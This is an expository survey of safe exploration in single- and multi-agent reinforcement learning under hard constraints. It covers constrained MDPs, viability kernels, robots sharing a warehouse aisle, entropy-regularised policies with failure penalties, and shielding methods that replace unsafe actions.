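# Safe exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning under hard constraints

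## What it means to explore safely under a hard constraint

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns to act through trial and error. Research on safe exploration deals with trials that can do damage. For example, a robot learning to drive by driving will learn to avoid walls by hitting them, unless its designers build in something that stops it. The problem is harder when even one accident is too many, and harder still when several robots learn in the same space, because what is safe for one then depends on what the others do at that moment.

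### Learning by trial

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic set-up as an agent interacting with an environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (for a warehouse robot, roughly its position, its speed and what is around it) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy can be random, so that in a given state the robot might brake with probability 0.7 and turn left with probability 0.3. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

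The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A learning agent typically starts without knowing P, so it has to learn about P by acting.

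Exploration means taking actions whose results the agent does not yet know, in case they turn out better than the familiar ones. The simplest method takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. At a probability of 0.05, a robot that makes 1,000 decisions per episode (one attempt at the task, from start to reset) takes about 50 random actions in each. Other methods, such as entropy regularisation, reward the policy for staying random. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, points out that the classical methods rely on random actions, which do not guarantee safety.

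Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, list the forms this assumption takes. Some authors bound the rewards, so that no single action can lose too much reward. Others reset the environment after each episode, or assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. None of these assumptions holds for a robot that can't recover after driving off a loading dock.

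### Costs and limits

The constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the model. A cost function c(s, a) might equal 1 when the robot collides and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises its expected reward subject to a limit d on the expected total cost of an episode:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

This is an expected-cost constraint. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute its popularity to its having the same form as the expected reward, which allows many existing methods to be reused. In particular, it allows Lagrangian methods, which subtract λ times the cost from the reward and solve the resulting ordinary reinforcement learning problem. During learning, they raise λ when the measured cost exceeds d and lower it when the cost falls below d. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of a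 violation. The drawback for safe exploration is that λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit.

A hard constraint must hold at every step, with no budget for violations. Kushwaha and colleagues give two examples. A robot arm must stay within its torque limit, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware, and a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from other vehicles.

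### Three strengths of promise

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements by strength. At the lowest level, a method only encourages the agent to respect the constraint, through a penalty or a limit on expected cost. At the middle level, the constraint holds with a stated probability, and at the highest level it holds at all times.

A learner that stays within an expected-cost limit of 0.1 collisions per episode can still collide about 1,000 times over 10,000 training episodes. The limit doesn't restrict how collisions are distributed, so it allows one collision in every tenth episode or ten in every hundredth. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept such limits for things like battery use, where some cost is tolerable. They object to them where any cost is catastrophic, and cite the threshold of 25 that researchers commonly use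 in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated tasks. They instead set the limit to zero. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero means that violations have probability zero, which makes the constraint hard. This holds in theory, but a learner that estimates its costs from a finite number of episodes cannot distinguish a violation probability of zero from one in a million.

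The strength of a probabilistic safety guarantee depends on the period it covers. The formula in Brunke and colleagues applies to each step separately. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a 1,000-step episode passes without a violation with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A bound over the whole training run is far more demanding. If a designer bounds the total risk by adding up the risks of the single steps, keeping the chance of any violation in 10,000 such episodes below 5% requires a risk per step below 5 in a billion.

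| Promise | What 10,000 training episodes may contain |
|---|---|
| At most 0.1 collisions per episode on average | About 1,000 collisions |
| Each episode free of collisions with probability 0.99 | About 100 episodes with at least one collision |
| The whole run free of collisions with probability 0.95 | No collisions in 19 runs out of 20, any number in the twentieth |
| Certainty at every step | No collisions, if the assumptions hold |

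Limiting the expected number of collisions also limits the probability of a collision, because the chance of at least one is never larger than the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to build a cost constraint. For an episode of T + 1 states and a tolerated risk δ, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. The subtracted terms add up to δ, so the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, and so is the probability of encountering one. With a discount factor γ below 1, the true risk can exceed δ slightly, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. A policy can also meet the risk limit and still violate the cost constraint. For example, with δ = 5%, a policy that enters a danger zone in 4% of episodes and stays there for 50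 steps is within the risk limit, but it averages two unsafe states per episode, far more than the 0.05 the constraint allows.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that their algorithm, SOOPER, satisfies its constraint in every training episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The constraint limits expected cost, so the theorem gives high confidence only about an average. If the limit is above zero, a run can satisfy the constraint and still include collisions.

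Mathematically, certainty means that the cost stays within its threshold at every step with probability one, or "almost surely". Wachi and colleagues note that such formulations usually bring more safety but less reward. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, a proof of certainty normally requires disturbances with a known bound. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, although they require accurate models and lead to some excess caution. It recommends soft constraints in simulation or where the system can recover, as from a slight overshoot in speed. Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees depend entirely on the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. If the floor is more slippery than the model allows, for example, a theorem proved for that model no longer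 applies to the robot.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Any of these guarantees can apply to the final policy alone or to every policy the agent tries during training. Only the second is safe exploration. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) treats this as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general.

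The literature does not always distinguish safety during training from safety after convergence, and a paper's title often doesn't show which it means. Wachi and colleagues surveyed several dozen algorithms, recording whether each has a proof of safety during training, after convergence, or both. They list constrained policy optimisation, one of the best known, as having neither. Many of the others have a proof only for after convergence. Those with a proof for the training period mostly constrain each step rather than the total over all steps. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the strictest combination, in which constraints must hold almost surely, even during training.

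*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that an agent can learn to act safely without exploring safely. Its algorithm identifies the unsafe actions after a finite expected number of trials, and from then on the agent can avoid them with probability one, but some unsafe events must happen first. These are harmless in a simulator, while on a warehouse floor each may be a collision. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner and colleagues aim for zero violations from the deployed policy, but they assume that violations during training do no harm and explicitly leave safe exploration out of scope.

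Yang and colleagues concede that safe exploration is unnecessary when a policy can be trained harmlessly in a faithful simulator or on enough recorded data. But they argue that such simulators are rare for robots and cars, because the physics is complicated and data for a particular task are scarce. A policy trained in simulation that keeps learning in the real world also encounters conditions outside the region where it is known to be safe. This argument seems right for fine-tuning on hardware, but it is weaker where engineers can freeze the policy before deployment.

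### States from which it is too late

To avoid accidents, an agent must also avoid states in which an accident has become inevitable. A robot that drives towards a shelf at 2 metres per second and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared needs v²/(2a) = 2 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres from the shelf, it will hit the shelf whatever it does. A check that looks only a tenth of a second ahead would miss this, because the robot will then still be about 1.3 metres away.

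*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary for this. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. Here, those are the states in which the robot touches the shelf. The viability kernel contains the states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. A state outside the kernel is unviable and leads to failure in finite time. For the braking robot, the kernel consists of the states in which the distance to the shelf is greater than v²/(2a). This threshold grows with the square of the speed, and at 4 metres per second it is 8 metres.

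Even inside the kernel, a wrong action can make failure unavoidable. At 2.5 metres and 2 metres per second, the robot has half a metre to spare and can coast for less than a quarter of a second before it must brake fully. The closer it gets to the edge of the kernel, the fewer of its actions keep it inside. Massiani and colleagues call a policy safe if it never reaches the failure set from any state in the kernel.

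This assumes that the robot's maximum braking is known. Yang and colleagues handle the more realistic case with a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs that satisfy the constraint and lead back into the set under every outcome the agent's uncertain model allows. Suppose the robot's maximum braking is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second squared. The agent has to plan for 0.8, so its stopping distance at 2 metres per second grows from 2 to 2.5 metres. If safe test stops raise the lower bound to 0.95, the distance shrinks to about 2.1 metres and the zone widens. In general, safe exploration progresses by using data from inside the zone to reduce the model's uncertainty, which allows a larger zone.

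### Two robots at one aisle

With several learners, the model becomes a Markov game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines this as a game in which N agents observe a shared state, each agent picks an action from its own set, and the next state depends on all the actions. The best that one agent can do therefore depends on the other agents' policies.

Suppose two robots, A and B, arrive at opposite ends of a warehouse aisle that is too narrow for them to pass each other. Each can enter or wait. Either may enter alone, but they must not both enter. Three of the four joint actions are therefore safe, and neither robot has an action that is unsafe by itself. A constraint like this, which depends on the joint action, is called a coupled constraint.

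The standard formalism fits this case a little awkwardly. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) defines a constrained Markov game in which every agent has its own cost functions and limits, and each cost depends on the state and that agent's action. A's cost of entering is therefore the same whether or not B enters. The conflict appears only one step later, when the state has two robots in the aisle. The same definition makes the joint policy factored, meaning that it is a product of individual policies and each robot draws its action independently. If A enters with probability p and B with probability q, both enter with probability pq. At p = q = 0.1, this happens in one meeting out of a hundred. Under a hard constraint pq must be zero, so one of the robots must always wait in that state.

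Viability also changes once there are two robots. Suppose robots A and B are 5 metres apart in the aisle, each driving towards the other at 2 metres per second, with the same brakes as before and no reverse gear. Together they need 4 metres to stop, so the state is viable if both brake in time. If B keeps driving, A cannot prevent the crash. Whether A's situation is viable therefore depends on B's policy, which keeps changing while B is learning.

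How much the robots know about each other depends on how they train. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes three arrangements. In the first, a central controller chooses all the robots' actions during and after training. This makes coordination simple, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots: ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million. In the second, each robot learns and acts by itself. In the third, which is the most common, the algorithm may use any information during a separate training phase, including the full state and the actions of all robots, and afterwards each robot acts on its own observations.

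*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach for cooperating agents. A typical version trains a central critic, a function that estimates the value of joint actions, and uses it to improve the separate policies. The critic is not used once the robots are at work. Because it takes both robots' actions as input, it can learn that double entries have low value. This helps prevent double entries in the warehouse only to the extent that training has changed the two policies accordingly. The designers can also add another safeguard, such as a shield that blocks dangerous actions.

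### What the learner must know before it starts

An agent with no prior knowledge of its environment cannot guarantee that it will explore safely. Liaw and Plaut illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action has unbounded positive reward and the other has unbounded negative reward. The only way to tell them apart is to try one, so no algorithm can do better than guessing. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) makes the same point about penalties. An agent that starts from a random policy has to violate the constraint often enough for the bad results to affect its estimates, however carefully the designer shapes the reward.

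The most common solution is to give the agent a safe starting point. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) argues that an agent without any information cannot guarantee zero violations, even with high probability, so it assumes a baseline policy that is already safe. Other work gives the agent a harmless fallback action or a human mentor it can ask. Liaw and Plaut doubt that mentors will be available for every deployed system, and their agent can always abstain without penalty.

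A learner that knows some safe actions may still be unable to explore beyond them. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives an example in which the learner can measure the constraint at its known safe actions any number of times. Even perfect measurements there do not show whether any other action is safe, so a learner that must stay safe never tries one. If the best known safe action falls short of the true optimum by c* per round, the learner's total shortfall over T rounds is at least Tc*.

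To expand beyond the region it knows is safe, the learner needs either a model of the environment or some regularity in the hazard, so that it can use its observations to infer the danger in places it hasn't visited. Yang and colleagues prove that once a feasible zone is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside. They argue that this requires some form of continuity. The usual form is a Lipschitz condition, which caps how fast a quantity can change. Suppose a robot in an unmapped corridor measures 1 metre of clearance and knows that clearance falls by at most half a metre for each metre travelled. It can advance any distance under 2 metres with certainty that it won't collide, then measure again and continue.

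The cap must be known in advance, and it helps only near familiar situations. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can do well if every situation is too far from the familiar ones. Their proof compares a world where acting always yields a payoff of 1 with a world where the payoff falls steadily with distance from the familiar situations. The agent cannot tell which world it is in without acting, which risks a loss proportional to the distance. If it never acts, it may miss the gain on every round.

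Recent theorems still depend on assumptions about the world. The SOOPER guarantee requires a prior policy that is already safe, a model whose error bars contain the truth with high probability, and dynamics and costs that obey Lipschitz conditions with known constants. The algorithm cannot check these assumptions without taking the risks it is meant to avoid.

For the two robots at the aisle, "both wait" is a safe starting point, but neither robot makes progress by staying there. If either robot can safely enter alone, a learner that records joint actions knows three safe combinations and has no evidence that the fourth, both entering, is safe. Two separate learners that each record only their own action will have seen "enter" turn out well every time, so neither has any evidence against entering together.

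## Proofs about entropy-regularised policy search with one agent

Entropy regularisation gives an agent a bonus for acting at random, which helps it explore but is dangerous next to a hazard. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), Massiani and colleagues prove that adding a large enough penalty for failure makes the most probable action in every viable state safe, but the random policy always has some probability of choosing an unsafe one. The proof covers a single agent's policy at the end of learning.

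### The objective and its solution

The entropy of a policy π in a state x is

H(π(·|x)) = −Σ π(a|x) ln π(a|x),

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is 0 if the policy always picks the same action, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, if the policy picks among n actions with equal probability. A robot that brakes with probability 0.7 and turns left with probability 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61, a little below the maximum for two actions, ln 2 = 0.69.

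The entropy-regularised objective adds this quantity to the reward at every step:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(xₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|xₜ)) ) ]

The temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. At α = 0 the objective is that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and when α is very large the reward hardly matters.

To find the best policy, one first computes a soft value q(x, a) for each state and action. This is the reward for taking action a in state x, plus all the discounted rewards and entropy bonuses that the best policy collects afterwards. If the action leads with certainty to the state x′, the soft value satisfies

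q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ α ln Σ exp( q(x′, b) / α ),

where the sum runs over the actions b available in x′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the last term would be γ times the value of the best action in x′. The logarithm of a sum is a smoothed version of that maximum. If x′ offers n actions that all have value v, it comes to v + α ln n, so a state is worth more when it has more good actions.

The best policy is then the softmax of these values:

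π(a|x) = exp( q(x, a) / α ) / Σ exp( q(x, b) / α )

Whenever an action's value drops by the temperature α relative to the others, its odds shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7, so α sets the scale on which differences in value affect the policy.

### Relative-entropy policy search and soft actor-critic

An older method with a similar name uses entropy for a different purpose. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, wanted to stop policy updates from throwing away information. An update that switches to the best action seen so far ends most exploration, and the learner can get stuck with a mediocre policy. They therefore maximise expected reward under a limit ε on how far the new policy's distribution of states and actions, p, may move from the distribution in the data, q:

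Σ p(s, a) ln( p(s, a) / q(s, a) ) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The solution multiplies the old probability of each action by exp(δ/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here δ measures how much better the action turned out than the estimated value of the state, and the algorithm computes η from the limit.

The method has no safety constraint, but its update multiplies the old policy's probabilities, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. If the data come from a policy that never takes an unsafe action, the policy after an exact update will not take one either, but it will also never try anything new. Conversely, if the old policy sometimes takes an unsafe action, no update of this form can remove that action completely. The starting policy also affects performance. In a simulated table tennis task, where the learner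 had to choose among ready-made strokes, Peters and colleagues found that a policy that started with a success rate of about 24% could stall at about 39%, while a better start led to rates of up to 59%.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximum-entropy learning can also be written as a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the policy towards a fixed reference that is the same in every state, such as choosing all actions with equal probability. In relative-entropy policy search, the reference is the most recent data, so it changes with every update. The entropy bonus therefore changes which policy is optimal, while the KL limit mainly controls how the updates approach the optimal policy.

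Later algorithms combine the two. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) sets a target for entropy and a limit on the KL divergence, and adjusts a multiplier for each. If the current policy's entropy collapses, the KL limit prevents any further update. A KL limit is also a weak safeguard against sudden danger, because practical algorithms usually apply it to an average over visited states. *FERPO* (2026) acknowledges that such an average does not bound the change in the worst state. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and the policy changes only in one state, which accounts for 1% of visits. The probability of an unsafe action in that state could rise from 1% to 30% in a single update, because this change has a divergence of 0.78 and adds only 0.0078 to the average.

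Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, made the entropy bonus practical for neural networks. A critic network estimates the soft values from stored experience, and an actor network learns to approximate their softmax. The original algorithm has no constraints, but a variant, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), adds a Lagrangian penalty for expected cost.

### Failure penalties without entropy

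A failure penalty subtracts a number p from the reward when the system enters the failure set. Engineers have long chosen p by rule of thumb. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that above some finite threshold for p, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that every unviable state leads to failure within some maximum time. Raising p further does not lower the reward, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty.

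The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the viability kernel. A safe policy starting inside the kernel can achieve a value that does not depend on p. Any policy starting outside fails within a known time, so its value falls without limit as p grows. Once the best value outside is far enough below the worst value inside, leaving the kernel is never optimal.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a version of this argument that is easy to calculate. An unsafe state traps the agent, which then pays a cost C at every step forever. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. The unsafe action then earns at most r_max for H steps and −C at every step from then on, whereas staying safe earns at least r_min at every step. Comparing the two sums shows that the safe action has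 the higher value if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

The delay H matters because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. A robot that has just missed its last chance to stop from 2 metres per second can take up to two seconds to hit the shelf, or 20 steps at ten decisions per second. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, C must exceed 7.2. If the crash could come up to 100 steps after the mistake, C would have to exceed about 37,600. *Safe Value Functions* finds the same exponential growth and recommends penalising the earliest recognisable sign of an unavoidable failure.

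The ordinary reward also affects the threshold. In one example from that paper, a simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the satellite receives a reward of 1 only at its target point and at zero speed, any positive penalty is enough. If it receives the reward anywhere near the target height, at any speed, the penalty has to be about 111, because it must outweigh the rewards the satellite receives in states from which it can no longer avoid failure.

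Penalties are less suitable for constraints that allow some risk. Another example in the paper has two actions, a harmless one with no reward and one that earns a reward of 1 and then causes failure. The constraint allows the agent to choose the failing action with probability up to 0.1. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always fails, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same value, so the penalty does not favour the mixture that fails with probability 0.1. A hard constraint avoids this problem because its solution never needs to mix safe and unsafe actions.

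### Why entropy steers a policy away from constraints

With an entropy bonus, a safe policy's return depends on how many safe actions each state has. The policy can choose only among viable actions, those that keep the system in the viability kernel, so its entropy is at most the logarithm of their number. On a grid where the agent can move in four directions, this limit is ln 4 = 1.39 in open space and ln 3 = 1.10 next to a hazard that rules out one direction. A policy that chooses evenly among its safe moves therefore loses 0.29α of bonus for each step beside the hazard.

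The effect spreads to states further away, weakening with each step. Moves towards the hazard lead to states with a lower entropy limit, so the best policy makes these moves less often. It still makes them sometimes, because excluding them would immediately reduce entropy. Massiani and colleagues argue that the most likely trajectories therefore drift away from constraints, and that the drift grows with the temperature.

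They prove part of this. Let A be the optimal safe policy at temperature α, and B the optimal safe policy at a higher temperature β. Policy A scores at least as well as B at temperature α, and B scores at least as well as A at temperature β. Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves

(β − α)(S_B − S_A) ≥ 0,

where S is the expected discounted sum of a policy's entropy. A higher temperature therefore never lowers the total entropy of the optimal safe policy. As the temperature grows without limit, the policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone.

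The paper interprets S as the number of viable options that the policy keeps open in the long run. An alternative, following *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019), would be to count the viable actions in the states the policy visits. But this would overrate states whose many viable actions mostly lead to states with few. Because S uses the policy's own choices, it is high only if the policy can spread its probability over actions that keep options open.

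A large S should make a policy more robust to action noise (random disturbances to the chosen action), because fewer of the possible disturbances are dangerous. This is plausible, but Massiani and colleagues support it only with experiments and leave a precise statement to future work.

### Why no penalty makes the random policy fully safe

So far, the policy could choose only among viable actions. A learner without a model does not know which actions are viable, so Massiani and colleagues replace the restriction with a failure penalty. Unlike in the case without entropy, no finite penalty reproduces the restriction exactly. The softmax gives every action some probability, including those that lead to failure, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

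Suppose a state has two safe actions with soft value 0 and one unsafe action with soft value −10. At temperature 1, the probability of the unsafe action is

e⁻¹⁰ / (1 + 1 + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.000023.

At temperature 2, the exponent is −5 and the probability rises to about 0.0034, almost 150 times its value at temperature 1. If the robot makes 1,000 decisions in such a state, the chance that it takes the unsafe action at least once is about 2% at temperature 1 and 97% at temperature 2. The unsafe value would have to be −20 to restore the original probability at temperature 2. This example keeps the soft values fixed for simplicity, but in a real problem they change with the temperature. Each additional robot that acts at random in this way adds its own chance of an unsafe action.

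The main theorem guarantees what the paper calls δ-safety, which is weaker than perfect safety. A policy is δ-safe if, in every viable state, each action that leads out of the viability kernel has a probability of at most δ. For any positive δ and any temperature, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy is δ-safe. A large enough penalty also brings the optimal policy's probabilities for viable actions as close as desired to those of the policy restricted to viable actions. Because δ limits each action separately, the total probability of three unsafe actions in a state can reach 3δ.

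The proof gives a penalty large enough for δ-safety. It has the form

p₁ = A + B α + α ln(1/δ) / u,

where A, B and u are constants of the problem. The penalty grows in proportion to the temperature, but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so making unsafe actions a thousand times rarer adds 6.9α/u. The constant u is the smallest discounted cost that can follow from an unsafe action if p = 1. If the penalty applies only at the moment of failure, a long delay makes u very small and the required penalty very large. A designer who can recognise trouble earlier can charge the penalty earlier and keep it smaller.

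The mode, the policy that always takes the most probable action, can be completely safe. With four actions, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1/4. If δ is below 1/4, no unsafe action can be the most probable, so the mode always picks a viable one. In the numerical example, the mode picks one of the two safe actions at either temperature. A finite penalty is enough for the mode because it only has to make unsafe actions less likely than the best safe one. It isn't enough for the random policy, which is completely safe only if unsafe actions have zero probability. The guarantee is useful because engineers often deploy the mode after training.

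Massiani and colleagues prove all this for finite sets of states and actions and for deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Safe Value Functions* suggests that the analysis without entropy should extend to noisy systems if the viability kernel is replaced by the set of states from which the system can avoid failure under every disturbance. It also suggests that failure penalties will make the policy worse if no such states exist. The paper notes that its analysis does not hold for neural networks. They do not store a separate value for each state, so lowering the value of one state can change the values of others, including safe ones.

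### Experiments on a cliff, a pendulum and a hopper

Massiani and colleagues first tested their ideas on a grid small enough to solve numerically. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the right-hand column. Three cells in the middle of the bottom row form a cliff, the failure set. Each move outside the cliff and the target column gives a reward of −1. In the "fenced" version, the agent cannot step into the cliff. As the temperature rises, the mode takes a wider detour around it. With entropy as the only goal, an agent that starts on the left heads for the top left corner and never reaches the target.

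The second version removes the fence and adds a penalty. An agent that falls stays in the cliff forever, but it keeps choosing among four actions and collecting entropy bonuses. With a discount factor of 0.95, these bonuses are worth up to 27.7α, which offsets part of the penalty. The experiments confirm that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty. A temperature that keeps a policy away from the cliff in the fenced version can therefore make it less safe when only a penalty protects it.

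The other two tests used soft actor-critic with neural networks. The pendulum starts upright and earns the most reward by leaning at 40 degrees, but its motor is too weak to hold it there. Leaning beyond 90 degrees counts as failure and carries a penalty of 90. The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and fails if it leaves a range of healthy postures. The paper's text gives the hopper's penalty as 500, but its list of settings gives 300.

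For each of ten temperatures, the researchers trained 25 policies from different random seeds, without adding noise to the actions. They then ran the mode of each policy for 100 episodes, adding a random disturbance of up to a given size to every action. The pendulum's actions range from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1. The table gives the average share of episodes without failure for four of the temperatures.

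| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The pendulum results fit the theory well. At low temperatures, the pendulum leans far towards the target, where a small push can topple it. At higher temperatures, it stays closer to upright, which earns less reward but leaves more room for error. The hopper results show a similar trend but are less regular. At temperature 1.0, the hopper failed in 11% of episodes even without noise, and the results varied widely between training runs. A safe mode would not have failed, so at least some of the trained networks did not reach the policy that the theorem describes.

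The hopper also performs worse at high temperatures. Its gait becomes slower, and in some runs it learns to stand still and collect only the reward for staying healthy. Massiani and colleagues attribute much of the variation to such suboptimal solutions. They warn that too high a temperature can prevent the agent from completing its task at all, but they also advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters.

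In these tests, unlike the cliff, a failure ends the episode, so the agent collects no more entropy bonuses. Losing them acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature, so the results might be worse on a system that keeps running after a failure.

### Safety after learning, and safety during it

None of these results guarantees safe exploration. The theorem describes the optimal policy, and the paper explicitly concerns what happens after successful learning. During training, soft actor-critic samples actions from its current stochastic policy, and its estimates include the penalty only after it has observed failures. Always taking the policy's most probable action during training would not solve the problem, because that action can be unsafe when the policy is untrained.

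Learning the size of the penalty does not prevent failures either. The algorithm in *ROSARL* (2023) starts with a penalty of zero and updates its estimate during training. In a grid with lava, the agent receives this estimated penalty each time it reaches the lava, so it enters the lava before it learns to avoid it.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers shows how few failures may be necessary. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) start from an existing controller and correct it only where it would lead to failure. They prove that the learner only needs to rule out the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the controller's choice as the best safe action is. In a test on a simple simulated hovercraft, the learner found a policy that was safe in nearly the whole viability kernel after 20 episodes and 196 steps. It entered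 the failure set four times, the last time in episode 15. Four failures is a small number for a learner without a model, but a hard constraint would have allowed none.

Some methods keep every policy within its limits during training, but the limits apply only to averages. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) requires certain expected totals to stay positive. It adds the logarithm of each total, multiplied by a small weight, to the objective. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a total approaches zero, so the updates approach the limit only from the safe side. The steps must be small enough not to cross the limit, and the paper identifies choosing the step size as the main difficulty.

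Other proofs concern state entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits over the states. A robot that turns left and right at random on one spot has high action entropy but low state entropy. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, maximise the entropy of visits to state-action pairs and penalise the square of any constraint violation. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem held only on average over all the policies tried in training, so a cautious policy could offset another's large violation. Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy is itself nearly optimal and that its expected violation is at most a chosen ε. This makes the final policy usable, but the guarantee still permits a small violation and does not cover the policies tried earlier in training.

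### Removing unsafe actions from the choice

A more direct approach is to remove the unsafe actions. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes the designer has a test g(s, a), which returns 1 if action a is permissible in state s and 0 otherwise. A learner based on soft actor-critic proposes actions without regard to this test. Before an action reaches the environment, a component called the Guardian checks it and, if it is impermissible, replaces it with the nearest permissible one. If the test is correct, this protects the system starting with the first step of training, however poor the learner's policy is.

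The test also affects what the learner learns. To estimate the value of the next state, the algorithm sets the probabilities of all impermissible actions to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. For the soft values 0, 0 and −10, this gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and exactly 0, whatever the temperature. The policy in this estimate can then be random only among safe actions, and the designer has no penalty to tune. (The printed formula subtracts the entropy term where the soft value equation adds it, which looks like a sign error.)

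Cai and colleagues prove that value updates restricted to permissible actions converge to a unique solution. Even with this restriction, each update multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of value estimates by at most γ. However, the proof covers updates that use the best permissible action, while the actual algorithm uses a probability-weighted average.

The estimated values also belong to a slightly different policy from the one the system follows. Suppose a robot can choose a speed of 0, 1 or 2, where 2 is unsafe, and the learner proposes these with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The Guardian turns every 2 into a 1, so the robot drives at speed 1 with probability 0.8. The value estimate instead rescales the probabilities of speeds 0 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.6. The learner's policy also stays unrestricted and may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the Guardian has to remain in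 place after training.

The experiments used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which the agent can take only 100,000 steps per game. The method also learned from recorded play. Its mean score was 3.02, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. RLPD, the same kind of learner without the new components, scored 2.07. The lead over the strongest competitor was smaller, with a mean of 3.02 against 2.69 and a median of 1.25 against 1.23. Removing the Guardian lowered the score in all six games where the researchers tried it, for example from 286 to 172 in *Amidar*.

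A comparison on three games shows why the method must also apply the test to its value estimates. One version replaced unsafe actions during play but learned from ordinary value estimates. It remained about as safe as the full method, but its estimates became unstable and its performance collapsed halfway through training.

Most of these measurements are of game scores, so they provide little evidence about physical safety. In one safety experiment on *Seaquest*, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. The Guardian should block every action that fails its test, so the recorded violations presumably include events that the test does not cover.

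The method needs a suitable test of which actions are permissible before learning starts. The convergence proof assumes that every state has at least one permissible action, which can be hard to ensure. If the test looks only a tenth of a second ahead, it may allow a robot heading for a shelf to take any action until the robot is almost touching the shelf, when no permissible action is left. A useful test therefore has to account for the viability kernel, the set of states from which the system can stay safe. Designers can compute such tests with formal logic if they have a model of the system, which for the robot would have to include its braking distance.

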